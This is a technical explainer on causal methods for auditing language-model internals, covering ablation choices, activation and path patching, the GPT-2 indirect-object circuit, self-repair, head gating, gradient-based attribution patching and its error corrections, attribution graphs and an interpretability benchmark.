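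All of these tests check whether two components are independent, but components of a language model rarely are, because they process the same prompt. With enough recordings, nearly every pair will show a statistically significant link. In the earlier example of 100 heads that respond to a prompt template, a test based on ordinary shuffling would find all 4,950 false links significant. Shuffling only among prompts with the same template would keep the template's influence in the shuffled data, so the false links would no longer appear significant. But the auditor can do this only for common drivers that someone has thought to record.

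## What ablation and patching experiments show

An auditor who intervenes doesn't have to find the common drivers first. In the running example, replacing B's activation leaves Y unchanged whether or not anyone has recorded S, because S still reaches Y through A. But the auditor has to choose what to put in B's place, and in a trained network that choice can greatly change the result.

### What to put in a component's place

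*Ablation* replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value to see what changes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common choices and add one of their own:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0. It asks what the network would do if the component wrote nothing at all.
- *Mean ablation* uses the component's average over a dataset. It asks how much the output depends on the way the component varies from input to input.
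- *Resample ablation* uses the component's activation on another input, chosen at random. It asks much the same question with a value that the component really takes.
- *Optimal ablation*, their proposal, uses whichever constant keeps the output closest to the original on average. It asks how well the network could do with no information from the component.

Two tiny networks show how much the results can differ. In the first, the component's activation is 9 or 11 with equal probability, and the output equals the activation. In the second, the activation is −1 or 1, and the output is its square. The table gives the average squared change in the output.

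| Replacement | Activation 9 or 11, output equal to it | Activation −1 or 1, output its square |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all of the 101 comes from removing the constant 10, which carries no information about the input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to avoid zero ablation, because later components may rely on an earlier one's average as a fixed offset. In the squaring network, the output is always 1, so the component's variation doesn't affect it. Zero and mean ablation change the output only because they set the component to 0, a value it never takes.

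Resampling keeps each component within its natural range but can produce a combination of activations that no prompt would. For example, one head may indicate that the missing name is Alice while the rest of the network indicates Mary. Li and Janson call this kind of damage *spoofing*, as distinct from *deletion*, the loss of the component's information about the input. All four replacements delete that information completely because none of them depends on the input, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must be spoofing. The optimal constant always does the least damage, because the average effect of a random replacement is an average of the effects of constants, which can't be lower than the effect of the best one.

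They measured the difference on unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes this example with "Mary". For the median attention head or MLP, the effect of optimal ablation was 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of resample ablation and 33% of mean ablation, so most of what the older methods measured was spoofing. Optimal ablation has drawbacks too. It requires fitting a constant for every component and every task, and the best constant can be a value that never occurs, such as the 10 in the first network.

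### Patching in both directions

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation from a run on a second, chosen input. For the sentence about Mary and John, the second input might be the same sentence with three unrelated names. The two prompts share their grammar and most of their words, so a copied activation is less likely to be inconsistent with the network's other activations. Li and Janson point out that such pairs are hard to construct for open-ended tasks. The copied activation also carries information about whatever the prompts have in common, so the component's full contribution may be larger than the effect of the patch.

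Call the original run clean and the other corrupted. *Noising* copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the right answer disappears. *Denoising* copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and checks whether the right answer comes back. The two can disagree about the same component. Suppose A, B and C are all 1 in the clean run and all 0 in the corrupted run:

| Output | Noising A | Denoising A |
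|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Answer lost | Answer not recovered |
| A OR B | No change | Answer recovered |
| (A OR B) AND C | No change | Answer not recovered |

Noising finds components the network needs, and denoising finds components that are enough by themselves to restore the output. Mueller (2024) recommends using both in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. In the last row, even using both misses A, which is part of the mechanism. Noising A changes nothing because B is still on, and denoising A changes nothing because C is still off.

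### Patching a single connection

Replacing an activation changes the input to every later component. To find out how one of those components uses the activation, the experimenter has to change it only in that component's input. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* for this purpose.

Take a network with two layers that each add to a running total. The first layer reads the input x and adds 2x. The second reads the total so far and adds three times that amount. An input of 1 gives a total of 3 after the first layer and 12 after the second. Now replace the first layer's output with 0, which is its value when the input is 0. The total after the first layer is 1, the second layer adds 3, and the result is 4, a drop of 8. If instead the experimenter makes the replacement only in what the second layer reads, the total stays at 3, the second layer adds 3, and the result is 6, a drop of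 6. So 6 of the 8 passes through the second layer and the other 2 goes straight to the output. (In a network with nonlinear layers the parts needn't add up so neatly.)

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths. The researcher duplicates every shared node until each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The paths thought to matter then receive the original input, all the others receive a different one, and the researcher measures how much the output differs from the original network's.

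Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first tested a well-known explanation from Elhage and colleagues of why, after a text has mentioned "Nathan", a model tends to predict "athan" when "N" appears again. In the minimal explanation, a head in one layer labels each token with the token before it. An *induction head* in a later layer then finds the label that matches the current token and copies the token that has that label. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept only the paths in this explanation in a two-layer model with only attention heads. Those paths scored 28% on a scale where 0% is as bad as randomising everything that passes through the induction heads and 100% matches the real model on every token. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, which pass on the token at their own position, raised the score to 49%. The minimal explanation describes a real mechanism but omits a large part of the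 induction heads' input.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of the Mary and John sentences became the standard example of tracing a behaviour back through a language model. The study used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It measured the *logit difference*, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before the model turns scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

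They began at the output, patching only each head's direct route to the final scores with activations from sentences containing three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, counting from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend to a name and copy it, so the team called them *name movers*. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so these heads normally work against the right answer.

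The team then investigated how the name movers pick Mary over John. A head's *query* is the vector that determines where it attends, so they patched only the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. The largest effects came from four heads in layers 7 and 8, which steer the name movers away from the name that appears twice. Repeating the procedure on those four revealed heads that attend from the second "John" to the first or to the word just after it, and then heads that feed into some of those.

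Patching also showed that the heads that detect the repetition mostly pass on the repeated name's position, not the name itself. When the team patched these heads with activations from sentences where the first "John" was in a different place, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as when they patched the four heads downstream. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. No dependence score could have settled this, since the heads' recorded activations might contain both the name and its position.

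The final circuit has 26 heads. With the output of every other head replaced by its mean, the logit difference was 87% of the full model's. The circuit also led to the prediction that, if the model finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, mentioning Mary twice as well should cause errors. The model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23% of sentences with an extra mention of Mary, against 0.4% of matching sentences with an extra mention of John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit.

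### Four tests of a circuit

A circuit that reproduces most of the network's behaviour may still be the wrong one. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* treats the whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its surroundings, then patches each in both directions. This gives four tests, which the post calls *sufficiency*, *necessity*, *completeness* and *independence*.

A chain shows how they differ. E copies the input X, C copies E, and the output copies C. X is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. One auditor claims that the circuit is C alone, and another claims that it is E and C together.

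| Test | Start from | Copy in | Passes if | C alone | E and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted run | Clean circuit | The clean answer returns | Pass | Pass |
| Necessity | Clean run | Corrupted circuit | The clean answer disappears | Pass | Pass |
| Completeness | Corrupted run | Clean surroundings | The clean answer does not return | Fail | Pass |
| Independence | Clean run | Corrupted surroundings | The clean answer remains | Fail | Pass |

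The necessity and completeness tests both combine a corrupted circuit with clean surroundings, but they hold different parts fixed. Copied activations stay fixed while the rest of the network recomputes. In the necessity test, C is fixed at 0. In the completeness test, E is fixed at 1 and C is free to respond, so C changes to 1 and the clean answer returns. C alone fails the completeness test because its value depends on something outside the proposed circuit.

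The post applied the tests to a small network for which several circuits had already looked equally good. Many of them had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one set of nodes, number 34, had the highest scores for both completeness and independence. The scores could not distinguish between versions of that circuit with the same nodes but different connections.

That tie is expected, because copying a node's activation affects every component that takes input from the node, whichever connections the proposed circuit includes. The post suggests that activation-based methods may have reached their limit here and that the next step is to study the weights. But it may be too early to give up on activations, because path patching also works on them and was designed to test one connection at a time.

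### Why no effect doesn't mean no role

Suppose Y is A OR B, and A and B are both 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves Y at 1 because the other is still 1. An auditor who ablates one component at a time would find that each has zero effect and conclude that neither matters, but setting both to 0 changes Y to 0.

The same thing happens with continuous values whenever an effect levels off. If A and B each add 4 to the input of a sigmoid neuron, the neuron's output is 0.9997 with both, 0.982 with only one, and 0.5 with neither. Together they account for half the neuron's range, but ablating either one alone lowers the output by less than 0.02, which is probably below any reasonable threshold.

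Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, meaning that each of several causes would have been enough on its own. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers overlook it because they have adopted the counterfactual theory of causation, which says that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Overdetermination is unusual in everyday life but common in neural networks, where researchers can often remove many parts with little loss of performance. He distinguishes it from *preemption*, in which one component is active and a backup takes over only if the first one fails. Preemption is easier to find because an auditor can ablate the components already discovered and look again, whereas with overdetermined causes the auditor has no indication of where to look.

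Ablating components one at a time keeps the search manageable but can miss a few of them. Mueller argues that these misses aren't random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will consistently miss the more redundant kinds.

A component can also matter to the explanation without affecting the output. Mueller re-examined an earlier study of how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list. The published circuit contained a layer-3 feature that responds to the next number in a sequence, but it showed no inputs to that feature because the original search had kept only components that changed the final answer. When Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead, he found a chain of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Wang and colleagues had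 similarly switched from measuring effects on the output to measuring effects on the name movers.

### Self-repair in language models

Wang and colleagues found preemption by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they ablated all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name to the output had started doing so. The team added eight of these *backup name movers* to the circuit.

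Part of the recovery came from the two heads that push against the right answer. *Copy Suppression (2023)* attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to them. These heads suppress names that earlier heads have already copied, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are removed. The backup heads work by a different mechanism.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect on ordinary text. They started from a head's *direct effect*, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If later components didn't change in response, ablating the head would lower that logit by the same amount. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They ablated every head of Pythia-1B in turn, using resampled activations from a million tokens of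 text, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it was usually incomplete. It also varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the prediction improved after the ablation.

Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the correct token's logit is 10 and the divisor falls by about 2%, the rescaling adds about 0.2 back. Ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 then lowers the logit by only about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation is especially prone to this problem.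 Zeroing one head in the last layer of a small model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect had been to increase that logit.

Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. If the experimenter removes the head, the neuron has nothing to erase, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda count the missing 0.7 as self-repair. But no other component has taken over the head's function, and 0.3 correctly measures how much the output depends on the head. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that effect was largest. The neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt, so an auditor can't list them once and freeze them.

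Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair does only limited damage to the search for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and stay near the top of the list even if self-repair hides half of their effect. The risk of missing a component is greater when it is borderline, or when the task is narrow and the repair is nearly complete. The name movers are an example of nearly complete repair. An auditor who ablated all three together and looked only at the 5% drop would have dismissed the heads that contribute most to the output.

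### Ablating components together

The obvious remedy is to ablate components in groups, but there are many possible groups. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. An auditor may therefore have to use synergy scores or gradient-based estimates of patching effects to choose which groups to try first.

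Removing components one at a time can miss their combined importance, even when the components are large. Wang and colleagues found that they could remove any one of GPT-2 small's MLPs except the first layer's and the model would still pick the right name. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer together, the model could no longer do the task.

They also used joint ablation to test their circuit. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. They call this completeness too, although it is a more demanding test than the one in the table. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone will have perfect faithfulness. But removing all of its heads leaves nothing of that circuit, while the full model still works using the other.

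"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether its circuit was complete by removing the same set of components from the circuit and the full model, then measuring the mismatch between their logit differences. There were too many possible sets to test them all, so the tests covered random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a greedy search that added one component at a time to maximize the mismatch. The random sets and the classes gave small mismatches, which suggested that the circuit was complete, but the greedy search found sets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A circuit can therefore pass many random checks and still fail a targeted one, so a claim that a circuit is complete means little unless the report describes how hard someone searched for failures.

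A joint ablation also needs a control, because removing enough of any network will damage it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they used gradient-based approximations to patching to rank heads and MLPs on each of 1,000 prompts, and defined the circuit as those in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They then compared setting the whole circuit to zero at once with doing the same to a random set containing equal numbers of heads and MLPs. On five of the six tasks, removing the circuit clearly did more damage.

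When Li and Subramani removed the circuits of the other tasks instead of the task's own circuit, accuracy fell by almost as much. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one way of choosing components and 5.4 with another. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs, so an auditor who had used only the random control would have mistaken general-purpose components for a mechanism specific to the task.

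Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific than those made of heads and MLPs, but much less consistent across prompts. The neurons shared by at least half of the prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with roughly 80% to 90% for heads and MLPs. Perhaps neither unit is the right size for describing how these models do a task.

### Fitting all the gates at once

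Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid listing the combinations by turning the search into an optimisation problem. They multiply each attention head's output by a *gate*, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (unchanged), and leave the model's weights alone. Gradient descent then adjusts all the gates together to minimise

−Σ log P(target text | prompt, gates) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(gate)

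The first sum measures how well the gated model predicts the right text. In the second sum, σ⁻¹ is a function that increases with the gate, clipped so that it never outweighs the first sum. A positive λ nudges every gate towards 1, and a negative λ nudges them towards 0. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ at zero, then continue from that point twice, once with a positive λ and once with a negative one.

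If a head helps with the task, its gate stays on even when a negative λ pushes it toward off, so the gate's value under negative λ measures how *facilitating* the head is. An *interfering* head harms performance, and its gate stays off even when pushed toward on. If the gate moves in whichever direction it is pushed, the head is *irrelevant*.

In the OR example, pressure to switch off would remove either A or B, depending on the random start. Over many fits, each would sometimes count as facilitating and sometimes as irrelevant. Nam and colleagues found something similar when they fitted gates ten times for each of four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three kinds of task. The table gives the share of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5, as a range over the four models.

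| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

They conclude that the models contain many different sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. The gap between the columns is good evidence of redundancy, but some of it may be fitting noise, since one lucky fit out of ten is enough for a head to count in the right-hand column. The mathematics results suggest that heads are less able to substitute for one another on harder tasks.

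To check the scores, the team switched heads on and off in the gated model, and performance changed as expected. This check is weak because the gates had been fitted to the same measure. A comparison with activation patching is more convincing. When the team took each head's highest facilitation score over repeated fits, the heads that patching had linked to particular tasks in one of the models scored significantly higher than the rest.

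A variant of the method fits one set of gates to remove one ability and keep another. The team tested these gates on a task they had not used for fitting, turning singular nouns into plurals. Gates meant to remove instruction-following cut accuracy from 98% to 0% when the model was given instructions, but only from 98% to 92% when it had to infer the task from examples. Gates meant to do the reverse cut accuracy on examples to 0%, as intended, but also reduced accuracy on instructions to 21%. Nam and colleagues take this as a sign that the two abilities use separable heads, but that the separation depends on the task.

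Causal head gating has two limitations for auditors. Closing a gate zero-ablates the head, so the method has all the problems of zero ablation. It also doesn't show what a head computes or where the head gets its input.

### What an intervention leaves to assumption

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers in this field make causal claims without stating the assumptions behind them. They list three for activation patching: the circuit includes all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. They also distinguish validation from identification. For example, a high circuit-faithfulness score shows that a circuit can reproduce the behaviour, but not that the full model produces it that way.

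Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. By Lin and Liu's standard, none included a full test that could have falsified its causal claim, and three had a partial one. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separating the two. In a second audit, two independent coders reviewed 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections. Between 19 and 26 of those papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved.

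The larger audit is weaker than it looks. The coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which aren't enough to tell whether a paper has a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed any. The smaller audit used the main texts, but it had a single coder and a hand-picked sample. Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits, but they also get parts of the indirect-object study wrong. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads, discovered the backup heads themselves, and published the completeness test that their circuit failed. Lin and Liu say that they patched ten heads and never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways.

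Part of Lin and Liu's argument also has a good reply. They take their model from econometrics, where researchers usually can't run the experiment, but an auditor of a neural network can. The auditor can directly measure the effect of a specified replacement on a specified set of prompts, without any identifying assumption.

The reply doesn't cover the step from that measurement to a claim about how the network normally works. Lin and Liu's three assumptions all concern that step, and the evidence from language models gives reasons to doubt each of them. The greedy search found gaps in a circuit that had looked complete, other heads started contributing when the name movers were ablated, and accuracy on one task fell just as far when Li and Subramani removed another task's circuit. An auditor can test these assumptions by repeating an ablation with a different replacement value, ablating the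 components already found and searching again, and measuring the effect on unrelated tasks.

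## How well gradient-based attribution predicts interventions

Patching measures a component's effect directly, but it requires a separate run of the model for each component. Gradient-based attribution estimates all the effects from a few runs. Some of the estimates are badly wrong, so an auditor who relies on them needs to know which components they tend to miss.

### From a patch to a slope

Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on a second prompt, and M the output measure, such as the logit difference. Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a). *Attribution patching*, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, treats M as a straight line starting at a:

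M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which M changes with each number in the activation. If a single activation goes from 2 to 5 and the slope at 2 is 0.4, the estimated change in M is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. This estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor series, and it is exact only if the slope stays the same from a to a′.

One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradient for every component at once. Attribution patching therefore takes two forward passes (one for each prompt) and one backward pass, however many components there are. For 10,000 components and 1,000 inputs, that means 2,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes instead of about ten million runs. The saving grows with model size. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind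 language model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

The same formula works for a connection, using the change in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) call this *edge attribution patching* in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. On average over three tasks, it recovered published circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that patches connections one at a time. But its scores correlated only weakly with real patching effects in a small model (R² = 0.27). A circuit search only has to rank the important connections near the top, so it can tolerate errors that would mislead an auditor who reads the scores as effect sizes.

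### Flat slopes and integrated gradients

Suppose a neuron's output equals its input x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 above that. On the original prompt x is 4, and on the second prompt it is 0. Replacing 4 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the slope at 4 is zero, so attribution patching estimates the effect as (0 − 4) × 0 = 0. In the other direction, replacing 0 with 4 raises the output by 1, but the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is (4 − 0) × 1 = 4.

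*Integrated gradients* replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the line between the two values. The result is exact if the average covers the whole line, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. As the value goes from 4 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first three quarters of the way and 1 for the last quarter, so the average is 0.25 and the change is 0.25 × (−4) = −1. In practice, one averages the slopes at a few sampled points. At 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, the slopes are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an estimate of −0.8.

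Using a separate path for every component would lose most of the saving in compute. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) instead introduces *EAP-IG*, which blends the token vectors of the two prompts in five steps, runs the model on each blend, and uses the average gradients for every connection. This takes about five times as much compute as edge attribution patching, regardless of the number of components. Because the other components also change along the path, the result is no longer strictly an estimate of the effect of patching one connection alone.

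On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching. Both kinds of circuit shared most of their components with reference circuits found by intervention, so overlap did not reveal the difference in faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap cannot replace measuring faithfulness.

Integrated gradients also avoids a failure that plain attribution patching has with some output measures. Researchers often measure a patch's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy) between the model's original and patched predictions. Before any patch, this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and plain attribution patching gives every component a score of zero.

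### Attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is a flat slope, which is especially common in attention. Suppose a head's attention scores for two tokens are 10 and 0, so almost all of its attention (0.99995) goes to the first. If patching the head's query makes both scores 0, the first token's share falls to 0.5, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only about 0.0005.

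An improved method, AtP\*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all queries and keys (the vectors that queries are compared with) takes less computation in total than two extra forward passes.

The other reason is that positive and negative effects can cancel in the estimate. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient slightly overstates the second effect, as −1, the estimate is zero. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 1, and blocking any other gives 0. AtP\* divides the sum by 11 instead of 12, so the score is 1/11, or about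 0.09, which is still below the true effect of 0.2 but no longer zero.

In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any alternative Kramár and colleagues tried, and the improved version did better still. They recommend using the estimates to shortlist components, then patching those in order from the highest score down. This reveals components whose scores are too high but misses those whose scores are far too low. To check for those underestimated components, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate a statistical upper limit on the effect any of them could have. The calculation assumes that effects within a group roughly add up, so it is least reliable where components back each other up.

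### How large the errors are

Kramár and colleagues tested whether the estimates rank components correctly, but not whether the estimated effect sizes are accurate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error in these sizes on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects.

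Their remedy is to add the next term of the Taylor series:

½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is a′ − a, and H contains the second derivatives of M, which describe how the slopes change. Calculating the term takes one more backward pass. H covers everything downstream of the component, so it includes curvature from later layers. In three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the neuron made the estimates worse.

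The table gives the errors in percent for some of the tests. The five-step version recalculates the slope and curvature at five points along the path. "Names" is the indirect-object task, and "facts" is factual recall.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | Five-step version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
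| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

In the second row, the patch changes the activation so much that a single correction overshoots. The correction also can't fix the estimate for the capped neuron, because the neuron's slope and curvature are both zero at x = 4.

The factual results are harder to explain. Integrated gradients with ten steps left an error of 63.9% on the last row, almost the same as the five-step version. Both methods should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. Either they need many more steps on this task, or much of the error comes from something other than the smooth curvature that Zhang and Wang describe.

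Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, which is part of the indirect-object circuit, ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution patching. The score flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

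Exact measurements of a few components can also help correct the estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) therefore patch a small sample of components, find the median error, and add it to every unchecked estimate. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with spending the same computing time on patching the components with the largest estimates. A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt. When they learned each component's typical error from calibration prompts and corrected for it, the error in the estimate of its average effect on factual completion fell by 75% to 79%.

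### Relevance propagation

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This older method works backward from the output score, dividing each layer's share among its inputs according to what each contributed. The rule for the coefficients depends on the type of layer. For an activation function, it uses the output divided by the input instead of the slope. For attention and normalisation, it treats the attention weights and the normalising divisor as constants.

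For the capped neuron at x = 4, the rule replaces the zero slope with the output divided by the input, which is 1/4. The estimate for a patch to 0 is then 0.25 × (−4) = −1, which is correct. But if the second prompt gives x = 2, the output stays at 1, so the true effect is zero while the estimate is −0.5.

RelP worked well on the indirect-object task. Over 100 prompt pairs, the correlation between estimated and measured effects for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP, using the same number of passes. This is the paper's most striking case, and the gains for attention outputs were smaller. Correlation ignores scale, so estimates that were all double the measured effects would still have a correlation of 1.

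### Dividing a vector into contributions

Relevance propagation is one of a family of methods that divide an output into parts. A word's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream, so once the normalising divisor is fixed, each component's output adds a definite amount to the logit, called the component's direct effect. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that continue this division backward through earlier layers. In these methods, the shares always add up to the logit, apart from constant bias terms. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron's total of 4, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the neuron's share.

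These methods treat parts of the network as fixed so that the components' shares add up to the output. ALTI-Logit and standard relevance propagation hold the attention weights constant, so neither gives any credit to the queries and keys that determined them. AttnLRP, a variant of relevance propagation, does give them credit. A component's share can also differ from its patching effect because later components may respond when it changes, as in self-repair.

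Ferrando and Voita's *information flow routes* (2024) apply the same idea to connections. Wherever several vectors add up to a vector y, the method scores each one, z, by how close it is to the sum:

closeness = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

The bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each vector's share is its score divided by the total of the scores. The method starts from the model's prediction and follows the largest shares backward to the input.

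Despite their name, these routes measure contributions to a vector, not bits of information. Suppose one component always adds 9 in some direction, and another adds +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on a yes-or-no message. When the sum is 10, their shares are 90% and 10%. When it is 8, they are 100% and 0%. The first component gets nearly all of the "flow" even though it never varies and so carries no information, while the second carries the whole bit of the message.

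The sources disagree about how far these routes count as causal evidence. *Activation Transport Operators* (Szablewski and Masiak, 2025) describes them as causally validated, while *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) calls the method non-causal. "Non-causal" describes the calculation better, because the calculation uses only vectors recorded during an ordinary run.

### Attribution graphs

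In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs*, which trace one response through learned features instead of heads and neurons. They first train a *replacement model*, in which sparse features replace the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

The features don't reproduce the MLPs' outputs exactly, so for each prompt the method adds an *error node* at every layer and token position, containing the difference. It also freezes the attention patterns and normalising divisors at their values on that prompt. This makes the path from one feature's output to a later feature's input linear, so the strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the later feature's input.

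An error node has connections to later features and to the output but no incoming connections, so the graph doesn't show where its contents came from. If features contribute 0.5 to a logit and error nodes contribute 1.5, three quarters of the total is unexplained. An experiment by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggests that this unexplained part can matter. They built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, with error nodes for what the autoencoders missed. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely damaged performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

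Because attention is also frozen, a graph can show what a head copied from a token but not why the head attended to that token. For the indirect-object task, it would show the right name reaching the output but not how earlier heads made the name-mover heads attend to that name. Anthropic researchers later extended the method by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two token positions.

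Because the graph describes a substitute model, researchers test its predictions on the original model. They suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the best-known example, a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph shows features for Texas between the question and the answer. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features drive the answer, but it can't rule out other routes through the error nodes or the attention patterns, because a graph can omit a route and still correctly predict the effect of changing the features it includes.

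### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most of these methods came with their own tests, which makes them hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests them on the same tasks, models and prompt pairs. Its circuit track uses the indirect-object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small model trained to contain a known circuit.

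A method scores the connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the scores, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It patches everything outside the circuit with activations from the second prompt and calculates

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit has every component patched. A value of 1 means the circuit alone gives the same logit difference as the full model.

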